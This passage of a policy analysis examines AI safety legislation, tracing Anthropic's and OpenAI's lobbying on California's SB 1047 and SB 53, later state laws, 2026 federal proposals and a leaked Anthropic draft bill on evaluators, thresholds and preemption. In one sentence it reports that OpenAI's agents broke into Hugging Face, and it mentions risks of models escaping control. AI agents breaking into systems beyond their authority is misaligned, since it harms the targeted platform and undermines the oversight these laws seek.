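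### Anthropic's requests, July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, which was about to consider amendments. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It said it "may or may not" support a version with only some of them. It agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core", that developers should have a safety protocol, be honest about it and have an incentive to make it work. Anthropic already had such a protocol, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had applied to two major product launches and thought a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

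Anthropic's most important request was to narrow the state's power to act before harm occurred. The bill required testing good enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and the state could sue a company whose protocol fell short. Anthropic wanted the state to act before harm only if a company had failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, had made materially false statements about it, or had created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Under this proposal, each company would decide what its protocol contained. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what worked. Its own policy was less than a year old, and the first launch had exposed many ambiguities in it. Detailed rules, it warned, risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

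That is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it leaves open who should judge a protocol. Under Anthropic's version, the state could have punished a company for ignoring its own protocol but not for writing a weak one.

Anthropic proposed liability instead. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the developer could share the blame even if a terrorist had misused its model. Anthropic called this the core of its proposal. It argued that a laptop maker cannot prevent such misuse, but a developer can train a model to refuse. This is the best evidence in the letter that Anthropic was sincere, because a company that only wanted to write its current practice into law had little reason to offer to share liability for other people's crimes. However, Anthropic described the clause as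 mostly a clarification of existing law, so it may already have faced some of that risk. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, which may be far less than the cost of a catastrophe.

Anthropic asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division. It feared that an agency with a vague mandate and no experience of building advanced models might follow a "political agenda" and harm startups as well as large developers. It proposed instead that an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, be able to raise the threshold for covered models, but did not propose a power to lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will need less computing, so a threshold that could only rise would cover fewer and fewer of them.

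The letter also asked legislators to drop the customer checks, on the grounds that they duplicated federal requirements. This was an overstatement, because the Commerce Department had proposed such checks for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not finalized them. Microsoft had suggested something similar in 2023. Another clause would have required uniform prices for computing and AI models. Anthropic bought computing and sold models, so it had a direct commercial interest in removing the clause, but it was also right that uniform prices had little to do with preventing catastrophes.

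Anthropic wanted whistleblower protection only for a developer's direct employees, and only for reports of false statements or breaches of the protocol. It said the bill's wording covered contractors from data labellers to food vendors and could encourage leaks of trade secrets. Its version would have given no new protection to an employee who thought the company was following a dangerous protocol, though California's general whistleblower law would still have applied.

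Several smaller requests would also have made the rules easier on developers. Anthropic wanted 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, no criminal penalties, and a requirement to store a dangerous model securely rather than delete it. Other requests are harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic wanted to fix wording that might have stopped outsiders from testing a model before the developer had tested it. Another change would have spared smaller firms by counting a company that adapts someone else's model as the developer of a new one only if it spent at least $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater.

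The imaginary firm in the worked example also asked lawmakers to remove enforcement that could begin before harm occurred, which was consistent with both a wish to lock in its present practices and a fear of the agency. Anthropic expressed that fear in its letter, though a company with narrower aims could have used the same words. The liability clause distinguishes the two motives.

### The amended bill and the veto

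In mid-August the committee cut the Frontier Model Division from the bill and greatly narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. It moved some of the division's powers to the Government Operations Agency, which could also issue binding rules for auditors. Customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protections stayed in the bill.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred and that ambiguous audit rules might distract auditors from safety. Anthropic could have stayed silent or opposed the bill, since legislators had not met its condition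 for support. It moved closer to supporting the bill, but Amodei did not ask the governor to sign it.

Two passages in the letter help judge Anthropic's later conduct. Amodei wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had established what worked. He also wrote that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval, so a good law needed "harder incentives", such as liability.

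OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day, opposing the bill. It argued that Congress should regulate the most advanced models and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. The letter therefore shows much less than Anthropic's about which clauses mattered to the company. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta, which released its own models openly, objected in particular to holding developers responsible for what others did with such models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a large backer of AI startups, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry.

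Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduces his message in its analysis of the bill that followed. He said that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a system was used in risky settings. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he set up a working group of academics and policy experts to recommend a better approach.

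### SB 53

The working group reported in June 2025 and favoured transparency, which it summed up as "trust but verify". In July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, which he had introduced earlier as a narrower bill, to put the advice into law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025). The bill requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model's risks at release, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

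The table follows Anthropic's main requests of July 2024 into both bills.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 when vetoed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | State guidance, and a duty to take reasonable care | Companies decide |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Narrower than before, but court orders still possible | Fines for breaking disclosure duties or the company's own framework |
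| Count the protocol's quality in deciding liability after a catastrophe | Yes | No |
| No new regulator | Division abolished, but a new board inside an existing agency | None; the state emergency office receives reports |
| No customer checks for computing clusters | Checks kept | No checks |
| Protect only direct employees who report wrongdoing | Broader protection | Only employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
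| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 adopted much of what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, including smaller points such as letting developers publish redacted documents if they keep the full version for five years. It left out liability, the only request that would have cost Anthropic a lot. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in other states had also shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

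The resemblance doesn't show that Anthropic wrote the bill. Legislators made many of the changes to answer opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which listed them shortly before the final vote. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the annual revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and made confidential the companies' assessments of risks from models used only internally.

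The fines are small. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum first penalty would have been $10 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to its full duties.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The theft of a model, for instance, counts only if it results in death or injury. In the *San Francisco Public Press*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weaker law to industry lobbying (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*) and reported that late amendments had left fewer employees eligible for whistleblower protection (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

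Much of what remained was already normal practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had published safety frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to do so. Developers also commonly released a "system card" describing each model's abilities and test results, and SB 53 lets them put the required report in that document. The law's new duties include reporting serious incidents to the state. Large developers must also send the state summaries of risks from internal use and give employees an anonymous channel for concerns.

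The law also makes a company's published framework enforceable. A company that ignores or misrepresents its framework can face a fine. But it can withdraw a commitment fairly easily by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other labs already followed. Support for such a rule reveals little by the tests set out earlier. Anthropic argued that companies under competitive pressure might otherwise cut back their safety disclosures. A mandatory rule would stop rivals from gaining by doing so, which would also protect Anthropic from being undercut.

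In its endorsement, Anthropic also asked for further changes, including more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Legislators had just removed a similar power, which would have let the attorney general change which developers the law covered. The amendments replaced it with yearly advice to the legislature from the state's technology department. In July 2024, Anthropic had wanted an agency that could only raise the threshold, but it now worried that the threshold might miss powerful models. It did not ask for liability, although a year earlier Amodei had told the governor that a law needed stronger incentives than publicity.

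The committee's analysis lists Anthropic as the only AI developer supporting the bill, alongside civil-society groups, unions and the bill's sponsors, including Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

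Its summary gives no position for OpenAI, Google or Meta. Amodei later wrote that at least one large company other than Anthropic had become neutral, but he did not name it. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had joined equivalent federal or European arrangements. SB 53 grants part of this request by letting the state emergency office accept federal rules that are at least as strict. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports similar clauses in the later New York and Illinois laws. SB 53's clause served OpenAI's stated wish for uniform rules, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was the firm that became neutral.

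### What the two bills isolate

The two California bills had the same author, governor and computing threshold, and the same companies lobbied on them a year apart. They come closer to a controlled comparison than any other pair among these cases, so they help test the reasons people gave in 2024.

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and so could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 kept the computing threshold and applied its full duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the same objection applied to it, but he signed it on 29 September 2025. Model size was therefore probably not his main reason for vetoing SB 1047. The burden on developers, or the strength of their opposition, explains the two decisions better. So does the fact that Newsom had commissioned the working group whose advice SB 53 was built on, which made the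 bill hard for him to reject.

In its 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI mainly argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate frontier models. By 2026 it was endorsing light state laws, though it still preferred federal rules. It may have given up on Congress, but the endorsements suggest that the contents of SB 1047 had mattered more to the company than its letter implied.

The comparison can't show which clause mattered most, because liability, audits, customer checks and the new board all disappeared together. Between the bills, Donald Trump also returned to the White House, and the failed attempt in Congress to ban state AI laws gave states a reason to write rules that industry would tolerate. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so the largest developers already had to prepare similar documents. A company that found SB 53 easy to comply with in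 September 2025 might have found the same bill burdensome a year earlier.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in 2025. The trade association CCIA complained in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that the bill would make developers liable for what third parties did with their models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to amend it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendments became law in March 2026 and brought the Act close to California's SB 53 (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Unlike California's law, the Act allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and has no whistleblower protections (Bloomberg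 Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* compares the two laws). SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and, according to KPMG, the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, repeats the disclosure duties of the other two laws and adds a yearly audit by an independent body. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) noted that no other American jurisdiction required such audits of AI labs. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups the three state laws around the shared elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

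OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* (2026) infers that neither expected the law to be onerous. That is reasonable, because the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety policies, not whether those policies are good enough. Less than a year earlier, though, California legislators had removed an audit clause to satisfy opponents. Either OpenAI had come to accept audits, or it thought a common set of state rules was worth accepting one extra duty.

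OpenAI explained its position by calling the three similar laws the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it named "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In 2025 the company had supported federal preemption because it feared a patchwork of state rules, which near-identical state laws would also prevent. But those laws would not stop a state from going further, as Illinois had just done, so by accepting them OpenAI gave up a protection that preemption would have provided.

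Andreessen Horowitz opposed the Illinois bill through the American Innovators Network, a group it backs. Build American AI, the nonprofit offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, announced its support only after the House had passed the bill unanimously. By then, supporting the bill required no sacrifice and could not have changed the outcome.

Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a startup lobbying group, argues that the template these state laws share may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else, because startups build on the largest models. The laws do not put their main duties on small companies, so any burden would have to reach them indirectly, through higher prices or tighter terms from their suppliers. That makes the laws a poor tool for keeping out newcomers. A large developer is more likely to gain from a light standard that several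 states have already adopted and that legislators elsewhere may copy.

### The Massachusetts proposal

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate was a harder test of the companies' support for outside scrutiny. It would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported in 2026 that the companies disagreed over the bill. Amodei has since listed Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic promoted bills stronger than SB 53.

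The Massachusetts proposal differs from the Illinois law, SB 315, in who judges safety. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own policies, whereas a Massachusetts evaluator would independently assess how dangerous its models are. The evaluator might find that a company had followed its framework perfectly but that the framework was inadequate. Companies that endorsed SB 315 could therefore oppose the Massachusetts proposal without contradicting themselves, and their split over it shows a limit to their agreement that was not visible in Illinois.

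Anthropic's position on mandatory evaluations is a better signal than its endorsement of SB 53, but an evaluation every four months would require less change from Anthropic than from a rival without outside evaluators. Anthropic has already given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access like an employee's, and says it is in early talks with other organisations. The requirement would still stop Anthropic from quietly ending its own arrangement, and a bad finding could hurt the company even if its competitors were unaffected.

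### Amodei's account of the talks

In early December 2026 Amodei answered critics of Anthropic's lobbying in a long post on X. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) published a full translation in its report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). In the post, Amodei recounts the talks over the two California bills and admits mistakes over a leaked federal draft.

Amodei writes that Anthropic soon concluded that Governor Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless a large AI company was at least neutral, and that every large company hated the bill. Anthropic did not yet count as large. He says he spent weeks reading the bill, talked to other companies about their objections, wrote several alternative structures and drafted most of the July letter himself. He then tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition and believes he nearly succeeded. The other companies decided that the amended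 bill was still too strict, and Anthropic thought further concessions would make it worthless. Amodei says he also phoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's cautious support.

The letters from OpenAI, Google and Meta support Amodei's claim about their hostility. The veto of SB 1047 fits his prediction, as does the signing of SB 53 after one large company had become neutral. But these are only two cases, and the working group could also explain the second. SB 1047 was vetoed even though Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, had said publicly that California should probably pass it. Amodei could reply that xAI was then too small to matter, but his rule is hard to test unless he says which companies count as large.

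Amodei denies that Anthropic settled for a weak law in SB 53. He says that the company had written a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill, and that the bill's authors had to compromise to win another large company's neutrality. The committee's analysis supports his account of a compromise, since it says legislators narrowed the bill to answer opponents. Wiener's announcement in July 2025 credited the working group instead, but the two accounts describe different stages of the bill. The group's advice explains why the bill concentrated on disclosure but not why it lost the audits, because the group's report also covered independent evaluation. Amodei is the only source for Anthropic's stronger draft, and he doesn't say what was in it.

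The letters fit less well with his claim that Anthropic sought the strongest law that could pass. In July 2024 the company said that its changes could broaden support for the bill, but it argued mainly that the clauses it wanted removed were bad policy. Those objections would have applied even if every other company had been neutral. When it endorsed SB 53, it referred to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" SB 1047. Anthropic was negotiating both for what could pass and for what it preferred, and the two often coincided. "Cautious support" is also a generous description of the August letter, which did not urge Newsom to sign.

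Amodei's record since then counts in his favour, because a company that had cited the youth of the field only to avoid regulation would have had good reason to keep citing it. In 2024 he wrote that stricter rules might make sense within two to three years, and in mid-2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory tests and audits that could block a model's release. He says that no other AI company had yet proposed this and that nobody had pressed Anthropic to do it.

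Amodei also blames safety advocates. He thinks that by promoting too strong a bill and making it a partisan cause on social media, they helped create the anti-regulation coalition that shaped AI policy in 2025 and 2026. It is at least as plausible that SB 1047 helped later laws pass, though nobody can know how a milder bill would have fared in 2024. Companies that had faced SB 1047 knew what a strict law might look like, and some may have accepted SB 53 to avoid a worse one. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed the California, New York and Illinois laws, made a similar argument about Congress to Transformer, saying that advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books".

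If Amodei is right that a state bill needs at least one large company to tolerate it, Anthropic's own preferences now matter much more than they used to. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion, more than OpenAI, so its support for the Massachusetts proposal would meet his condition without Google or OpenAI. Anthropic can therefore no longer explain a weak state law by saying the law needed another company's consent.

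## Anthropic's leaked federal bill and its rivals, 2026

Companies that accept a state law can still ask Congress to override it. In June 2026 Anthropic published proposals for federal law. Over the next four months, a federal agency forced the company to take its best models off the market. In October Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence, so an analyst can compare what the company recommended in public with what it circulated in private.

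### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

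It is not clear whether the government acted reasonably. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Stratechery) stressed that many facts were in dispute. It reported that Anthropic insisted there had been a misunderstanding, while White House officials suggested the company's leaders had been careless about national security. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the government treated companies alike.

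Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. A federal judge issued a temporary injunction against the Defense Department on 26 March, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company was also preparing to go public. Anthropic had both political and commercial reasons to fear another sudden withdrawal.

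### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, asking Congress to adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws that dealt with the same risks. In the blueprint, OpenAI treats similar state laws as a step towards preemption, although its support for them had looked like a substitute for preemption.

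OpenAI also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models before release. Under its proposal, developers would publish safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year, and there would be no blanket exemption from liability for severe harm. Mandatory evaluation was a real change from 2025, when OpenAI had asked for a voluntary partnership. But CAISI would have no power to block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Leading companies already let CAISI test their models voluntarily, so the new requirement would add little to what OpenAI was already doing.

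Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analysed the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. She found that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, the threshold definitions and the institutions that would assess the models. For example, OpenAI did not define "severe risk", the term that determines when the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability apply. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI proposed that CAISI work out the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

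Khan worries that if Congress overrode the states first, working state laws would disappear while the federal system was still years away. The 2017 House draft on driverless cars had the same flaw. Khan points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

The imbalance may have an innocent explanation, since lawyers know how to write a preemption clause but nobody yet knows how to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI could still have added a sentence asking that preemption start only once CAISI's methods were ready.

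Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Quartz (2026) quotes the company's view that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". The framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

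Outside evaluators would see the unredacted reports and the most capable models, and would publish whether they agreed with the company about the level of risk. Anthropic (2026) went further here than the Illinois law, which requires only compliance audits. It also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. Its remedies included public ratings, random assignment of evaluators, and pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

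Anthropic offered legislators several options for blocking unsafe models. An agency might itself bar a company from releasing more models until it corrected a violation, or it might have to sue. If a catastrophe was imminent, an order could take effect at once and lapse unless a court upheld it. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as missing reports or an evaluator's finding of a significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger. Listing these options did not commit Anthropic to any of them, so the framework left open how strong a blocking power the company would accept.

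The framework was firmer on state law. Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override the states unless it enacted a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Anthropic wrote, preemption should cover only the functions Congress had expressly taken over.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had persuaded her to join.

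The 269-page draft applied its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says these developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a report before releasing a new model and report accidents to CAISI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also lists mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the audit requirements greatly expand on those in Illinois's SB 315.

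Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that, in return, the draft would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States would mostly keep their authority over how businesses use AI and over consumer products, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The expiry date makes preemption much less of a lock-in, because Congress would have to act again to extend it. The clause still met opposition from both the right and the left. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

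On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* says that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. FRONTIER would require licensed outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk.

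The June frameworks show roughly where the two companies stood. OpenAI had asked for much the same mixture of disclosure, audits and preemption two days before the Great American AI Act appeared. Anthropic's condition on preemption applied to both bills, and neither company's framework amounts to support for either bill's text. Amodei was still encouraged by the direction in Congress, and wrote in December that he had thought 2026 was the first time federal legislation might do more than override the states.

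Two months after FRONTIER was introduced, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. The differences between the two bills are therefore somewhat like a request for amendments, although Anthropic described its draft as a version of its June framework, not a rewrite of FRONTIER.

### The leaked draft

The document ran to 37 pages, each marked "Privileged & Confidential", and was last edited on 29 September. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) noted that the text never named Anthropic and treated its origin as unverified. Within days, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. He said policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill.

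The leaked bill was unfinished. The findings section was empty, the penalties were blank or in brackets, and the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act was only one possible title. Drafters often leave dollar amounts for legislators to fill in, but these drafters had already written detailed instructions on how a judge should treat a request to block a model.

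In some respects the draft was stronger than other American proposals. Its definition of a frontier model started at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and included computing used to modify a model after its first training run. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026), one of the draft's harshest critics, preferred it to FRONTIER on required security measures, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. The last two are among the dangers that worry safety researchers most. The security rules also suited Anthropic, whose business depends on nobody stealing its models, but the public would gain too, because a stolen model is beyond the reach of every other safety rule.

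### When the government could stop a model

The Commerce Department could seek to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

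Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law. The numbers do come from there, but California uses them mainly to decide which risks a company must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government could intervene. A threshold that is acceptable for reporting could therefore prevent the government from acting. The word "imminent" makes intervention harder still. In June, Anthropic had defined a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and had mentioned imminence only as a reason to act faster. If an evaluator thought that a model had a 5% chance of helping someone cause a pandemic over the next five years, most people would call that risk material, but a judge might well not call it imminent.

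Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read blogger on AI, agreed that the thresholds had always been a compromise between industry and safety advocates. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the compromise was out of date because the balance of power had changed. One of his reasons was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July.

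If a risk met the threshold, Commerce would have to petition one federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from anything an independent evaluator had reported. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a suspension might do to the developer, its users and the public.

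Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group that had sponsored SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. The objection is a little too strong, because the judge would already have found an imminent risk of catastrophe before weighing the harm from an order. In a close case, though, the omission would give an unsure judge a written reason to refuse the order.

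Cimino compared the procedure to occupational safety law, under which the government can ask a court to act quickly in an emergency. Mowshowitz replied that this law lets a judge grant a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that workplace accidents, however serious, do not threaten society as a whole. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. Anthropic's June framework had included nearly the same power among its options.

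Cimino also described the clause's aim in milder terms than the clause itself uses. He said that Commerce should be able to ask a court to block a model if the request was "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". Under the June framework, an evaluator's finding of significant risk would have been enough for the agency to seek a remedy. Under the draft, the finding could only be part of Commerce's case, which the agency had to prove itself to a judge who owed the evaluator no deference. Cimino accepted that the bar could not be "so high that the power never gets used", but he did not say which of these conditions Anthropic would drop.

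### Evaluators and later rules

Outside evaluators would examine the largest developers' models every 180 days. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own fitness, and a developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". Accountants are also paid by the companies they audit, but American accountants need a licence, and a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The draft neither required evaluators to have a licence nor gave Commerce the power to set standards for them. It banned fees that depend on the result, which would stop an outright bribe, but a developer could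 still choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

According to Hashim, the draft would never have let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. This makes self-certification hard to defend as a temporary measure. Anthropic had written in June that a mature independent evaluation industry did not yet exist, and a licence that nobody could obtain would delay evaluations altogether, but these are reasons to start without standards and add them later. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, said that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

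This clause is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier positions. When the company endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. The draft came just over two years after Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047. It added duties, as he had predicted in that letter, but would have left no agency able to add more.

The evaluator clauses are hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic already gave outside evaluators extensive access, so lenient evaluators would mostly have helped competitors that did not. Anthropic would still spend less complying with an easy rule than a strict one, and it may also have distrusted the agency that would have issued the licences.

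### State powers

Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation of AI developers, but states would keep their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection. Hashim considers most of this similar to FRONTIER. Either bill would displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft would go further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk.

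Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. He is right about state courts, which would lose a power they could use today. The effect on the federal government is less clear. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model, but Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers.

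The evaluation clause would also have affected a state proposal that Anthropic had supported, the Massachusetts plan for outside evaluations every four months. The federal ban on state evaluation rules would have blocked that proposal, or overridden it if it passed, and replaced it with evaluations every 180 days by evaluators who certified themselves. Anthropic may have seen Massachusetts as a way to press Congress to act. But by the standard it had set in June, a weaker federal rule should have left the state's rule in place.

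Cimino defended narrow preemption in general, citing federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for an AI bill that placed no limit on the states, which fairly describes the bargain Obernolte had sought. He said the draft's language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought this was better than defending the clause but still unacceptable, because Anthropic had always made a very strong federal standard a condition of preemption and the draft did not provide one.

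If Anthropic wrote the clause as a concession to Republicans, it is weak evidence of what the company would freely choose and better evidence of what it would accept. A first draft also sets the starting point for bargaining, and FRONTIER already offered its opponents preemption, so Anthropic had little to gain by offering them more.

### Protection against a hostile executive

Some critics thought fear explained the draft better than greed. Hashim called it the work of a company that had been targeted by "a capricious executive branch" and now wanted to protect itself. Mowshowitz had written that Anthropic was more afraid of rules against itself than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

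Events support the first part of that reading. The June framework came out two days before Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and the draft came three months afterwards. A company that had just lost its best products for nearly three weeks would want a judge to examine the evidence first, and it might not trust the same department to license evaluators or write new standards. Anthropic had also voiced this fear before the Trump administration returned, warning in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047 that a new state agency might follow a political agenda.

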